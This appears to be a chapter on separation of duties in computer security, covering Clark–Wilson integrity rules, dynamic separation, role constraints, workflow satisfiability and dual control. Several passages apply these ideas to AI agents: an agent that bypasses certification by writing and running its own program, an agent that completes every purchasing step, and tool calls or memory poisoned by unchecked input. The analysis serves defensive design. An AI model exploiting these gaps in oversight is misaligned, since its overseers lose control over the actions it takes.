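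One of Bishop's examples, a company that requires two officers to sign any check for more than $75,000, fits both. His other example fits only one. On Berkeley versions of UNIX, a user can switch to the all-powerful root account only if she knows the root password and belongs to a group called "wheel". The second condition is useful because somebody who steals the password still needs an account in that group. But one administrator can satisfy both conditions, so a dishonest one doesn't need an accomplice.

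A firm can also separate duties without a two-key lock. For example, a bookkeeper writes in the ledger and a reviewer compares it with the bank statement, and each needs only one permission. A two-key lock separates duties only if different people hold the keys and neither can get the other's, because one person with both keys can open it alone. Saltzer and Schroeder say that the lock's owner can make different programs, organizations or people responsible for the keys.

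Ordinary file permissions in 1975 couldn't express a rule such as "change this file only if two users agree". For such rules, Saltzer and Schroeder suggest a protected subsystem, a set of programs with sole direct access to certain data. Other programs can reach the data only by calling the subsystem. The firm could keep its approvals in such a subsystem, which would record a large approval only after two managers had asked for it. The bookkeeper's program would also fail, because nothing outside the subsystem can write to the file.

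### Old decisions and scattered checks

Complete mediation takes a lot of computing time if every access is actually checked, so most systems check once and remember the answer. In UNIX, a program that opens a file gets back a file descriptor, which it uses for later reads and writes. *Design Principles* points out that the descriptor keeps working even if the file's owner withdraws permission. Suppose the firm moves its treasurer to another job at noon and withdraws her permission to write to the payment file, but her payment program has had the file open since nine. She can keep writing payment orders until the program closes it.

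Saltzer and Schroeder anticipated this problem. They advised designers to be skeptical of remembered results of access checks, and to update them whenever somebody's authority changes. They also acknowledged that cutting a user off in the middle of a job can be very disruptive. Smith considers it efficient to ignore the change, but sees major risks where programs run for a long time across several machines. A similar problem can arise with people when somebody alters a payment after a colleague has approved it.

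Smith's broader complaint is that complete mediation has "failed to thrive". On a network, no single component has enough information to make the whole decision. Smith (2012), in *Security Design Principles*, a longer version of the same article, gives the example of an email with a virus. The first filter examines only packets, the small pieces in which data travels, and can't recognize a virus in them. It passes the message to other servers that check for viruses and spam, and the recipient may then check a digital signature. The firm's purchasing software and its bank split the decision on a payment in the same way.

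Smith based his verdict on his own experience and on a review of twelve textbooks and several teaching standards. He didn't measure how often real systems skip a check. He also grants that operating systems check file permissions, so his objection applies much better to networks than to a single machine.

NIST still endorses the idea. Its *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022) quotes Anderson at length and says that protective mechanisms must be non-bypassable, evaluatable, always invoked and tamper-proof. It applies these criteria to any control function that provides protection, not only to access checks. But guidance doesn't show that anyone meets the requirement, and Smith was talking about practice. A firm that can't put one monitor in front of everything can still make sure that no payment gets through the last step unchecked. If the bank's payment service accepts orders from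 only one program, that program is the place to check the approval.

### A monitor enforces the policy it has

Even a perfect monitor enforces only the policy it is given. If the firm lets the treasurer write to both the approvals and the payment orders, the monitor will correctly allow her to do both. It also cannot help when an intruder uses her account, or when a program she runs secretly does something she did not intend, because those requests arrive with her permissions. A monitor that checks an AI agent's actions has the same limit.

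Some policies don't fit into a plain access matrix. Suppose two managers may each submit and approve invoices, but neither may approve her own. Both need permission to write to both files, and the matrix doesn't record who submitted which invoice, so the monitor has to keep a history and check it. NIST notes that some access rules depend on timing, sequence and prior access.

The Air Force mainly wanted to stop people from reading secrets. A firm also needs its records to be right, and a bookkeeper with authorized access to the ledger can still enter $84,000 instead of $48,000. In 1987, David Clark, one of the researchers on the Multics kernel, and David Wilson proposed nine integrity rules to address this problem.

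## The Clark–Wilson model of fraud control in computers

Clark was a computer scientist at MIT, and Wilson worked for the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, they argued that most businesses need integrity more than secrecy. Integrity means that data are correct and change only in proper ways. A rival who reads the firm's ledger may learn something useful, but an employee who can alter it can steal $48,000. Clark and Wilson wanted to stop every user, "even if authorized", from changing data in ways that lose the company's assets or corrupt its accounts.

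Military access rules were designed to protect secrets rather than prevent fraud. The best-known set, the Bell–LaPadula model of the 1970s, gives each file a label such as "secret" and each user a clearance. As de Koning (1995) summarizes it in *Security within Financial Information Systems*, users may read files at or below their own level and write to files at or above it. The writing rule prevents leaks, but it would be unsuitable for a ledger because it lets a clerk with the lowest clearance write to the most secret file on the machine.

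In 1977 Kenneth Biba inverted the model. He ranked data by integrity and, in the strictest version, barred programs from reading anything less trustworthy than themselves or changing anything more trustworthy. This keeps unreliable data out of the ledger, but it also blocks invoices, which come from outside and haven't been checked yet. Some program has to read the invoices and write to the ledger, so it needs an exemption, and Biba's rules don't specify what an exempt program should check.

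De Koning, an auditor, gives the example of a storekeeper who records incoming goods in an inventory file that the company also uses to check on him. He should therefore change the file only through a program that compares his entry with the purchase order and keeps a record for others to review. The Bell–LaPadula model does not account for such programs.

### Consistent with itself, consistent with the world

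Clark and Wilson took two mechanisms from accounting. The first is the well-formed transaction, in which users change data only through programs that keep it consistent. When the firm pays for its machine, the payment program reduces both the cash account and the debt to the supplier by $48,000. It makes both changes or neither, and it keeps a log, much as bookkeepers used to write in ink and correct mistakes with a new entry. This gives internal consistency, meaning the records agree with one another.

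Records can agree with one another and still be false. A computer normally can't check external consistency, the match between its data and the world, because it can't detect, for example, whether a machine listed in its records is in the warehouse. Clark and Wilson relied on separation of duties for this check. They divided a purchase into four steps: authorizing the order, recording the arrival of the goods, recording the arrival of the invoice, and authorizing payment. Payment should go ahead only if the other three steps are in order.

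Someone who controls every step of a purchase can order a machine from a fictitious supplier, record a delivery that never happened, enter a fake invoice and pay it. Every program works correctly and the books balance, so the only error is that the inventory lists a machine the firm doesn't have. The firm can instead have the manager authorize orders, a storekeeper record deliveries, the bookkeeper enter invoices and the treasurer authorize payments. When no machine arrives, the storekeeper records nothing and the payment program blocks the payment. This works only if the storekeeper looks for the machine. If he marks every order as delivered when it appears on his screen, nobody has checked that the machine arrived, even though four people took part.

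### The nine rules

The model divides data into two kinds. Constrained data items are those the integrity rules protect, such as the ledger and the list of suppliers. Unconstrained data items are everything else, including new input such as an unchecked invoice. A transformation procedure is a program that performs a well-formed transaction, taking the constrained data from one valid state to another. An integrity verification procedure checks that the constrained data are valid at the time it runs, as a bookkeeper does when balancing the books.

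*Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989) summarizes the nine rules. People must certify that a system meets the five C rules, and the computer enforces the four E rules. The table applies all nine rules to the invoice.

| Rule | Requirement | The $48,000 payment |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Verification procedures must properly confirm that all constrained data are valid | A month-end check compares the ledger with the bank statement and the inventory with a count of the machines |
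| C2 | Each transformation procedure must leave valid data valid, and a certifier lists the data it may handle | A certifier tests that "Pay invoice" records the payment and cancels the debt together |
| C3 | The permissions listed under E2 must separate duties | A certifier confirms that nobody can both order and pay |
| C4 | Each transformation procedure must log enough to reconstruct what it did, in a file that allows only additions | The log shows who paid which invoice, and how much |
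| C5 | A transformation procedure must turn unconstrained input into valid data or reject it | "Enter invoice" rejects a bill that matches no order |
| E1 | Only transformation procedures certified for the data may change them | The bookkeeper's homemade program can't write to the approvals file |
| E2 | The system lists which user may run which procedure on which data, and allows nothing else | The treasurer may run "Pay invoice" on the main bank account |
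| E3 | The system authenticates every user who tries to run a transformation procedure | The treasurer logs in before she pays |
| E4 | Only someone authorized to certify a procedure or data item may change its permission lists, and that person may not run or use it | Whoever certifies "Pay invoice" can't pay invoices |

The rules overlap. At a workshop on the model in October 1987, the group on auditing wanted to drop E1, E4 and C3 because it considered them special cases or consequences of E2. Keeping them separate is still useful because they guard against different mistakes.

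### Who may run what on which data

Under rule E2, each permission is a triple of a user, a program and a set of data. Suppose an assistant may run "Pay invoice" on the petty cash account and "Show balance" on the main bank account. The triples prevent her from paying invoices from the main account, which she could do if the system kept only separate lists of the programs and accounts she may use.

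The computer can enforce the triples perfectly and still let one person do everything, if the list allows it. Rule C3 therefore requires someone to check that the list separates duties. This takes an afternoon in a small firm. William Murray, also of Ernst & Whinney, doubted that people could do it at a large company. His example, in Katzke and Ruthberg, was IBM's Advanced Administrative System, which had tens of thousands of users and processed hundreds of thousands of transactions a day.

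An early audit found many users with conflicting permissions. The developers replied that this was a matter for the users' managers, but as the system grew, few managers could know every dangerous combination. IBM therefore built a "conflict matrix", in which the owner of each type of transaction listed the types that nobody should hold along with it. The matrix was meant only to advise managers, but later audits still found too many exceptions, so IBM made the system refuse conflicting permissions unless a security administrator overrode it. Murray concluded that a computer can and must enforce C3. The matrix compared permissions when a manager granted them, so it did not track who had handled a particular invoice.

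Murray also described how managers innocently got around such rules by giving an employee a second user account when the job required two permissions that an application refused to combine. Clark and Wilson acknowledged the general problem in their comments after the workshop, writing that "It is people who commit fraud, not processes or principals." A computer can't determine whether two accounts belong to the same person. The only remedy they saw was more separation of duties, requiring two people to register each new user.

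### Who may change the programs

The other rules all depend on the programs, so whoever controls the programs can bypass them. If the treasurer could certify her own version of "Pay invoice", she could leave out the check that the goods were delivered and then pay an invented supplier. Rule E4 prevents this by barring her from running any program she certifies. Clark and Wilson considered this the most basic separation of duties, and applied it to the people who write a program as well as those who certify it.

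But E4 doesn't stop a programmer from writing a program that secretly sends every hundredth payment to her own account and waiting for the honest treasurer to run it. Only a competent certifier who is independent of the programmer can prevent that. For the workshop, William Shockley of Gemini Computers proposed a design with three separate groups. Programmers could write programs but couldn't even view the constrained data. Certifiers could examine a finished program but not alter it, and ordinary users could run only what the certifiers installed.

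### Untrusted input

Rule C5 covers programs that bring outside information into the protected records. Such a program must either turn every possible input into valid data or reject it and change nothing.

IBM's system did this in several stages. It first checked the format and whether an account number existed. If a clerk typed a customer number, the system displayed the customer's name and address so the clerk could check it. Before saving, it showed a summary of the transaction and asked the clerk to confirm it. This would help a bookkeeper notice that she had typed $84,000 instead of $48,000. It wouldn't stop her from entering a false invoice on purpose, because she would confirm that too. A false invoice can satisfy every check on its format, so the payment program still has to compare it with an order and a delivery that other people recorded.

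### The proof and what it rests on

Clark and Wilson argued by induction that the data stay valid. A verification procedure confirms that the data are valid at the start. Certification under C2 and C5 establishes that each transformation procedure leaves valid data valid, and under E1 only these procedures can change the data. The data therefore remain valid after any number of procedures in any order.

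The logic is sound if every certification is correct and the procedures run one at a time, or as if they did. The nine rules don't cover the second condition, and without it two copies of "Pay invoice" could both find the same bill unpaid and pay it twice.

The workshop's group on assurance, whose report Earl Boebert of Honeywell wrote, was most doubtful about the word "valid". A certifier examining one program will naturally check the data it touches, but the proof requires all the constrained data to stay valid together. A "pay invoice" program might settle each bill correctly and still take the firm over a spending limit recorded in another file. A certifier could avoid this problem by defining "valid" as "the books balance", but then the proof would guarantee very little, since users could corrupt the accounts in any way that kept them balanced. The group's spokesman said there were "lots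 of toy systems that seem to look secure." The group asked for a proof that a computer could check, even if the proof covered only a trivial system.

Clark and Wilson replied that they wanted firms to run the verification procedure repeatedly, just as firms balance their books every year even when their daily controls are good. If its only purpose were to provide a formal starting point, they could have used an empty system, which is valid because it has no data to be wrong. They also wanted the procedure to include checks outside the computer, such as counting stock. The assurance group worried that programmers would write the procedure from much the same specification as the program it checks, so both would omit the same things. A physical count avoids much of this problem, but it takes time and finds errors only after they occur.

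### Choosing the participants at random

The proof covers the data's internal consistency. Whether the data match the real world depends on dividing duties among different people, and this safeguard fails if those people collude. Clark and Wilson accepted this limit, as auditors do, but thought that separation of duties had worked very well in practice. To make collusion harder, they suggested picking the people for each operation at random, so that a conspiracy would be safe only by chance.

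Suppose eight people can authorize payments, and the computer picks one of them at random after the bookkeeper enters an invoice. If one of the eight is her accomplice and the other seven would all notice a fake invoice, she has a 1 in 8 chance of getting one fake payment through and a 1 in 512 chance of getting three through out of three. These odds no longer hold if she can keep withdrawing and resubmitting an invoice until the computer picks her accomplice.

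A workshop group whose report Wilson wrote tried to rank forms of separation. It considered having two people type in the same data weak, and preferred having two people reach the same result by different and independent means. The group also suggested rotating jobs and giving the parties conflicting motives to strengthen separation. The group had no measurements to support this ranking and recommended more research.

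### Could military labels do the job?

Clark and Wilson concluded that military labels weren't enough to protect integrity, which needed separate mechanisms from those that control disclosure. This mattered in practice to computer makers, who had already built machines that enforced labels to meet the Defense Department's criteria for secure computers, known as the Orange Book.

Theodore Lee of Trusted Information Systems argued in a paper for the workshop that labels could enforce the model with two natural extensions. Labels would name categories of data instead of ranks, and some programs would be partially trusted to read from one category and write to another. For example, the storekeeper's "storekeeper" label wouldn't let him write to files labeled "inventory". He could change the inventory only through a certified program that could read his input and write to those files.

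Shockley designed a more detailed scheme, with separate categories for each program and data item, and planned to demonstrate it on his company's security kernel. But his labels couldn't fully express rule E2. He reported that Clark, when presenting the paper, had insisted that a system be able to let a user run one program on one file and a second program on another file, without also letting her run the first program on the second file. Shockley conceded that his clearances were "not capable of providing this granularity of control", so he added a protected list of triples that the system would check before starting a program.

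The workshop group on granularity, whose members included Murray and the computer scientist Dorothy Denning, accepted that Lee's approach would probably work. But they didn't find it very useful, because they thought users shouldn't have to force one kind of policy into the form of another. The assurance group, which included Clark, Lee and Shockley, found several existing or planned systems that could enforce the E rules, some with labels and others with tables or capabilities. It called enforcing them "a solved problem", and its doubts were mostly about the C rules.

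Lee and Shockley were therefore right that a firm could build the model on military machines. But Shockley needed a separate list, which supports Clark and Wilson's claim that labels alone weren't enough. In either design, someone has to decide whether "Pay invoice" is correct and which duties conflict, and a label only records that decision.

Robert Courtney, a security consultant, doubted more broadly that any general integrity policy could be useful, because the data quality a firm needs depends on how it uses the data. For example, the first three digits of a local phone number are enough to work out roughly where a person lives, but calling that person requires all of them. He also warned that companies would reject any approach that made their existing programs obsolete.

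### From theory to ordinary computers

The 66 participants in a second workshop, in January 1989, couldn't agree on a definition of integrity, according to Ruthberg and Polk's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Data Integrity* (1989). They did agree on the need for research into separation of duties and for ways to implement the triples, and they opposed writing an integrity counterpart to the Orange Book so soon. The National Computer Security Center's *Integrity-Oriented Control Objectives* (1991) later proposed revising the Orange Book itself to cover integrity.

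Ordinary business computers could already enforce part of the model. De Koning explains that on IBM's AS/400, a program could use its owner's permissions while it ran, so a firm could block the storekeeper from the inventory file but let him run a program that updated it. Unix's "set user ID" setting worked similarly. De Koning was more worried about certification. The model depends heavily on correct application programs, but businesses kept changing theirs, and certifying one version of a program such as "Pay invoice" proves little about the next. He also thought that businesses' procedures for developing and changing software were getting weaker.

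The problem is greater when a program writes or selects its own steps, as an AI agent does. If the agent only chooses among certified procedures, the induction still holds, because it covers any order of steps. The records stay consistent with one another, but an agent that can run all four purchasing steps can still pay a fictitious supplier. If the agent writes a new program and runs it immediately, nobody has certified it, and the agent is both its author and its user, which E4 is meant to prevent.

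C5 matters because an agent's tool call may contain values copied from an unchecked invoice. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that such a call can be well formed, so the software that executes it must also check that its values have proper authority. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) cites Clark and Wilson as a source for a related rule, which requires at least two independent principals to support an item in an agent's memory before the item gains more authority.

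## Deciding who may take which step

Clark and Wilson's rule E2 requires a list of who may run which program on which data, but somebody still has to decide what goes on the list. Under static separation, a firm checks permissions when an administrator grants them, so that one party never holds all the permissions a task needs. Under dynamic separation, people may hold overlapping permissions, but the system records who did each step of a particular case and bars that person from the other steps. It checks this record every time somebody tries to act.

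### The clerk, the officer and the supervisor

*Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (Nash and Poland, 1990) compares the two methods in a purchasing department. An invoice goes through three steps. Someone enters it in the system, someone verifies that the goods arrived at the agreed price, and someone authorizes the payment. With static separation, only data entry clerks enter invoices, only purchasing officers verify them and only supervisors authorize payments.

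Nash and Poland thought that real offices don't work this way. An officer with nothing else to do will enter invoices when they pile up, and a supervisor may verify a complicated one herself. But no officer verifies an invoice he entered, and no supervisor authorizes payment on an invoice she verified. They therefore proposed a looser rule, under which a user may perform a step on an item if she has permission for that kind of step on that item and has performed no other step on it. This rule, which they called object-based separation of duty, is a form of dynamic separation.

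They wrote both versions in transaction control expressions, a notation that Ravi Sandhu published in 1988. An expression lists the steps an item must go through and the roles that may perform each one, and assumes that a different user performs each step. In the static version, the line for the first step is "enter • clerk". In the dynamic version, it becomes "1: enter • clerk = 1, officer = 1, supervisor = 1". The number in front is how many votes the step needs, and the number after each role is how many votes a person in that role casts, so any one of the three can enter the invoice. Officers and supervisors can verify it, and only supervisors can authorize payment.

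Under the looser rule, Theodore Lee's plan to enforce Clark and Wilson's model with military labels has a weakness, because the labels identify roles. To let officers help with data entry, the firm would have to give them permission for both entering and verifying, and then nothing would stop an officer from doing both on the same invoice. Nash and Poland concluded that rule E2 therefore has to name individual users.

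### Storing names on the invoice

Their method of enforcement is simple. Each user has a list of the kinds of step she may perform. Each invoice gets a label when the system creates it, with one space for every kind of step. A space starts out marked either "not permitted" or "not yet executed", and when somebody completes the step, the system replaces the marker with that person's user ID. Before each step the system checks three things:

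- the step is on the user's list;
- the label permits that step on this invoice;
- the user's ID does not appear against any other step.

The label can also keep the steps in order, since the system can block a payment from being authorized while the space for verifying is empty. If somebody changes the amount after an officer verified the invoice, the system can reset that space to "not yet executed", and somebody has to verify the invoice again.

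The rule can stop work when staff are away. Suppose an officer enters the $48,000 invoice just before everyone else who could verify it goes to lunch. He has permission to verify it, but his ID is already on the label, so the rule blocks him. Nash and Poland expected staff in this position to break the rules, for example by borrowing a colleague's password. They proposed letting another authorized user repeat the earlier step. A clerk still at her desk repeats the entry without changing any data, her ID replaces the officer's, and he can then verify the invoice. They compared this to crossing out a signature on a paper form and having someone else sign and take over the responsibility.

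| Event | Enter | Verify | Authorize |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system creates the record | not yet executed | not yet executed | not yet executed |
| The officer enters the invoice | officer | not yet executed | not yet executed |
| The officer tries to verify it and the system refuses | officer | not yet executed | not yet executed |
| The clerk repeats the entry | clerk | not yet executed | not yet executed |
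| The officer verifies it | clerk | officer | not yet executed |
| The supervisor authorizes payment | clerk | officer | supervisor |

This works only if the clerk looks at the paper invoice. If the officer invented the bill and she repeats his entry as a favor, he has in effect both entered and verified it, and the label no longer shows that he did both. The firm would need a separate log, like the one in Clark and Wilson's rule C4, to find out.

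Nash and Poland reported that the method had been very effective in practice and added little overhead, though they gave no figures. They warned that its designer must understand how the steps depend on one another, because an unusual but valid label might otherwise allow a step that leaves the invoice in an invalid state. They also discussed a conflict that the label can't show, in which the data concern the user herself. For example, a supervisor may authorize her own expense claim without having performed any other step on it.

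### A role rule that holds while the policy fails

Static separation usually relies on roles. Li and colleagues distinguish the policy a firm wants from the role rules it uses to enforce that policy. Suppose a task needs n permissions, p1 to pn, and the firm wants at least k people to take part, where k is more than 1 and no more than n. The system meets the policy if no group of k − 1 users together holds all n permissions. When k is 2, this means no single user holds all of them.

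Firms usually enforce separation of duties with mutually exclusive roles. In the basic form, nobody may hold both of two roles. More generally, a constraint names m roles and a number t, and nobody may hold t or more of those roles. A firm can easily satisfy these constraints and still violate the separation-of-duties policy, because each constraint limits what one user can hold, while the policy limits what a group of users can hold between them.

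In Li and colleagues' example, buying goods requires at least three people, and the person who orders may not also pay. Engineering and Quality can each place orders, Warehouse checks deliveries, Accounting checks invoices, and Finance authorizes payments. Suppose the firm's only role constraints are that nobody in Finance may also be in Engineering or Quality.

| User | Roles | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
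| Alice | Warehouse, Finance | check deliveries, authorize payments |
| Bob | Accounting, Quality | check invoices, place orders |
| Carl | Engineering | place orders |

Everyone obeys both constraints, and nobody can both order and pay. But Alice and Bob together hold all four permissions, so two people can complete a purchase that is supposed to take three. The firm can fix this by also making Warehouse, Accounting and Finance mutually exclusive. Checking the delivery, checking the invoice and authorizing the payment then takes three different people, and Alice has to give up one of her roles.

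The new constraint also forbids some safe staffing arrangements. Suppose Alice works in Warehouse and Accounting, Bob only in Finance and Carl only in Engineering. A purchase needs all three people, as the policy requires, but Alice breaks the constraint by working in two departments. Wang and Li (2007), in *Direct Static Enforcement of High-Level Security Policies*, say that role constraints are usually stricter than the policy, and that for some policies no set of role constraints fits exactly.

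A user barred from a role can also get its permissions through other roles. *Mutual Exclusion of Roles as Means of Implementing Separation of Duty* (Kuhn, 1997) describes two mutually exclusive roles, P and Q, where Q has permissions b and c. If role R also has b and role S also has c, a user in P can take R and S and get all of Q's permissions. Kuhn proves that exclusion is safe if nobody can be assigned two exclusive roles and every permission in an exclusive role belongs to that role alone. It isn't enough for each of the two roles to have some permission that the other lacks. He also shows that once any two roles exclude each other, no role can contain both, so the system can't have a "root" role that includes all the others.

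A weaker version lets a user hold both roles but not use them in the same session. The American standard for role-based access control calls this dynamic separation of duty. The name is confusing, because Li and colleagues show that the constraint doesn't separate duties. An employee can log in as a buyer, order a machine, log out, then log in as a payer and pay for it without breaking the constraint. With Nash and Poland's label, the system would stop her because it stores her ID with the order.

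### How hard the checks are

Li and colleagues worked out how much computation each kind of static check can take. Checking the policy directly is coNP-complete, which means that a violation is easy to demonstrate once found, in this case by naming the k − 1 users and adding up their permissions. Confirming that no violation exists may require checking a vast number of groups, and no known method is always fast.

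The problem is manageable when a policy requires only a few people. If it requires two, the program examines each user separately. Li and colleagues cite a European bank with about 40,000 users and 1,300 roles. Requiring three people there would mean examining up to 800 million pairs of users, and requiring four would mean examining up to 11 trillion groups of three. Wang and Li designed an algorithm that reduces the number of users and groups to check. Since most firms require two or three people, direct checking is often practical.

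Checking role constraints is fast at any size. The program counts how many of the listed roles each user holds, and when an administrator gives somebody a new role, it only has to check that person. But the firm also needs to know whether its constraints enforce its policy, and that problem is also coNP-complete, even in the simplest case, where pairs of exclusive roles are supposed to stop one person from doing everything. Li and colleagues found this surprising and thought it cast doubt on an approach that researchers had used for years without question. The problem is hard because the check has to cover every combination of roles the constraints allow, including combinations that no employee has yet.

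In practice a firm can give this question to a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to satisfy a list of conditions on true-or-false variables. Kuhn's four roles make a small example. Suppose a task needs permissions a, b and c, and only P has a. The solver considers an imaginary employee, with one variable for each role she might hold, and these conditions:

- she holds P, to get a;
- she holds Q or R, to get b;
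- she holds Q or S, to get c;
- she does not hold both P and Q.

The solver finds that the imaginary employee can hold P, R and S but not Q, which is the loophole Kuhn described. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the constraints enforce the policy. For a policy that requires k people, the same method uses k − 1 imaginary employees. SAT solvers solve most of these problems quickly, but they aren't guaranteed to do so for every one.

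The bank would have to repeat this verification only when it changes a role's permissions or the way roles inherit from one another. With direct checking, it would have to repeat the slow calculation whenever an employee gets a new role, which happens much more often. Banks and other large organizations also tend to have far fewer roles than users. Li and colleagues quote an estimate that puts the number of roles at around 3 or 4 percent of the number of users. They therefore thought that role constraints might well need less computation overall, but considered it most promising to have a program generate the constraints from the policy. Wang and Li gave priority to direct checking because it is the simplest method and doesn't forbid safe arrangements. Neither paper settles which method is better, since that depends on the policies that real organizations use.

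Some commercial software still offers only the basic mechanism. Evolveum's *Segregation of Duties* (2025), the documentation for the identity management product midPoint, describes rules that make one role incompatible with another. When an administrator assigns a conflicting role, the software can refuse, remove the older role, ask a manager to approve an exception, or just record the conflict. Evolveum plans to add more complex rules. Until then, a firm that wants three people involved in every purchase has to work out which pairs of roles to exclude, and may well make the mistake that let Alice and Bob complete a purchase between them.

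### Bob changes jobs

Even a correct static policy has a gap, because it restricts only the permissions people hold at one moment. In Li and colleagues' example, Bob has permission to order goods and places an order. The firm then moves him to another job and replaces that permission with one to authorize payments. He can now authorize payment for his own order, and every static check passed because he never held both permissions at once.

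Li and colleagues suggest clearing unfinished orders out of the system before withdrawing Bob's old permission, or keeping a history for those orders, which amounts to adding dynamic separation for them. With Nash and Poland's label, the firm wouldn't need to do anything special, because Bob's ID would still be on the order.

MidPoint reports a conflict if an administrator assigns somebody two mutually exclusive roles, even when one runs from Monday to Wednesday and the other from Thursday to Sunday. Evolveum lists this as a shortcoming, but it would catch a job change like Bob's, at least until somebody deleted his old assignment.

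### When nobody is left to finish

Strict rules can also make a task impossible to complete. In the simplest case, a task has two steps that different people must perform, but the office has only one employee. Researchers call the problem of deciding whether a task can be completed under such rules the workflow satisfiability problem. In *On the Parameterized Complexity and Kernelization of the Workflow Satisfiability Problem*, Crampton, Gutin and Yeo (2012) define the input as a set of steps, a set of users, a record of which users may perform which steps, and a set of constraints, such as "different people must do these two". The output is a plan that assigns an authorized user to every step and obeys every constraint, or the answer that no such plan exists. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) draws on research into such constraints to assess whether an AI system's separate permissions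 would together let it carry out a workflow.

Rules about who may take which step can make a task impossible to complete, even when every employee is authorized for every step. *Fixed-Parameter Tractability of Workflow Satisfiability in the Presence of Seniority Constraints* (Crampton, Crowston and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of an expense claim with four steps: preparing the claim, approving the claim, preparing the payment and approving the payment. Each approver must be senior to the person who prepared what they approve. Different people must prepare the claim and the payment, different people must approve them, and whoever approves the claim may not prepare the payment. The office has three employees, Alice, Bob and Carol, all authorized for every step. Alice is senior to Bob and Carol, neither of whom is senior to the other. Only Alice can approve the claim or the payment, but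 the same person may not approve both, so no expense claim can be paid.

If the firm drops the seniority rules and only requires that the approvers be different people from the preparers, a plan exists. For example, Carol prepares her claim, Alice approves it, Bob prepares the payment and Carol approves the payment. With three employees, in every valid plan, the person who prepared the claim also approves the payment. Alice has still checked the claim, but the firm probably wanted someone other than Carol to make the final decision. It could add a rule against this, but would then need a fourth employee.

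A policy can also be impossible to meet because the task has too few steps. Wang and Li consider a task that needs two permissions and a static policy that requires a clerk, an accountant and a manager to take part. The task never needs more than two people to cover both permissions, so the firm can't meet this policy however it assigns the permissions. It would have to divide the task into at least three steps.

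Finding a valid plan is NP-hard, even if every constraint only requires two steps to go to different people. Each step can be drawn as a dot and each person represented by a color, with a line joining two dots when different people must do those steps. A valid plan colors the dots so that no two joined dots match. Deciding whether a given number of colors is enough is the graph coloring problem, which is known to be NP-hard. A program that tries every plan has n^k possibilities to check for n people and k steps, which is a trillion for 100 people and six steps.

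Most workflows have only a few steps, though, and the better algorithms take advantage of this. Crampton, Gutin and Yeo divide the steps into blocks and give each block to one person. For each user and each possible block, their program checks whether the user has permission for every step in the block and whether any rule forbids one person from doing them all. It then looks for a set of allowed blocks that covers every step exactly once. Six steps have only 64 possible blocks, including the empty one. The running time grows roughly in proportion to 2^k(c + n²), where k is the number of steps, c the number of constraints and n the number of users. For six steps and 100 users, that formula gives less than a million if there are few constraints.

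Speed matters because many systems need to solve the problem while people are working. *On the Workflow Satisfiability Problem with Class-Independent Constraints* (2015) explains that when a user picks a step, the system must check both that she is authorized and that letting her do it wouldn't make the rest of the task impossible. Nash and Poland's three checks leave out the second condition. If an office's only supervisor enters an invoice, the system accepts her entry, and then nobody can authorize the payment until someone else signs for the entry in her place. A system that looks ahead would stop her from entering the invoice. It can look ahead by running the same algorithm again, treating the person who did each finished step as the only user authorized to do it.

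General-purpose software doesn't always solve these problems. *Tight Lower Bounds for the Workflow Satisfiability Problem* (Gutin and Wahlström, 2015) reports on experiments in which a SAT solver and a commercial optimization program failed on many hard cases that specialized algorithms solved within a few minutes.

### Results that lost their support in October 2026

Gutin and Wahlström also tried to show that the specialized algorithms were close to the best possible. Their argument, like several others in this field, relied on an assumption about how hard SAT is. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), from 1999, concerns 3-SAT, in which each condition involves only three variables. Under ETH, there is some c greater than 0 for which every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs time 2^(cn). Under the strong version (SETH), roughly, no algorithm does much better than trying all 2^n combinations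 as the conditions get longer.

Both are false. OpenAI published a refutation in October 2026 with a computer-checked proof, and Anthropic followed with its own, as Lance Fortnow of the blog Computational Complexity recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The following lower bounds for workflow satisfiability therefore no longer have support from these hypotheses:

| Constraints in the workflow | Lower bound | What it assumed |
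|---|---|---|
| Only limits on which steps one person may combine | No algorithm takes 2^o(k), where o(k) grows more slowly than k | ETH |
| The same | No algorithm takes 2^(ck) with c below 1 | SETH |
| Any that treat all users alike, such as "at least three people must take part" | No algorithm takes 2^o(k log k) | ETH |
| The same | No algorithm takes 2^(ck log k) with c below 1 | SETH |
| Any relation between the users who do two steps, such as seniority | No algorithm is much faster than trying all n^k plans | ETH |

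These bounds may still be true, since, as Fortnow stresses, the failure of the two hypotheses doesn't make their consequences false. The new algorithm also gives nothing new for NP problems in general, because translating a problem into 3-SAT can add too many variables. Researchers now have to find another argument for the bounds, or a faster way to assign people to steps.

The NP-hardness and coNP-completeness results did not use either hypothesis, so they still hold. They rule out fast general algorithms only if P and NP are different, which is still an open question. Wang and Li's 2010 proof that the general workflow problem is "W[1]-hard" also holds. It suggests that no algorithm can limit the steep growth in running time to the number of steps, but this implication depends on an unproven assumption. Crampton, Gutin and Yeo had cited two reasons to believe that assumption, and only the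 one that did not rely on ETH remains.

OpenAI's algorithm changes nothing for a firm that checks its roles with a SAT solver. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm tries every combination unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

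## Approvals that need two or more people

Dual control requires two or more people to agree to the same action. A system that enforces it has four parts: a proposed action, a quorum (the minimum number of approvers), a record of what they approved, and an executor (the program or device that checks the record before it acts).

Suppose the firm requires two of its three directors to approve any payment above $25,000. The bookkeeper proposes the $48,000 payment, two directors approve it, and the payment program counts their approvals before it sends the order to the bank. If the bookkeeper can write to the record of approvals, or if another program can pay without checking it, requiring two approvals gives no protection. Preventing these bypasses is easier than making sure the payment program does what the directors thought they were approving.

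### Missile crews and a sealed box for banks

The US military's two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon. Each of the two people must be able to recognize an incorrect or unauthorized step, so someone who doesn't understand the procedure doesn't count. In a Minuteman missile launch center, two officers check that a launch order is authentic and turn their keys together, at switches too far apart for one person to reach both. A launch normally takes the crews of two such centers. The rule applies to the people who carry out the order, but the president can give it alone, and the officers' authenticity check doesn't cover whether the order is wise.

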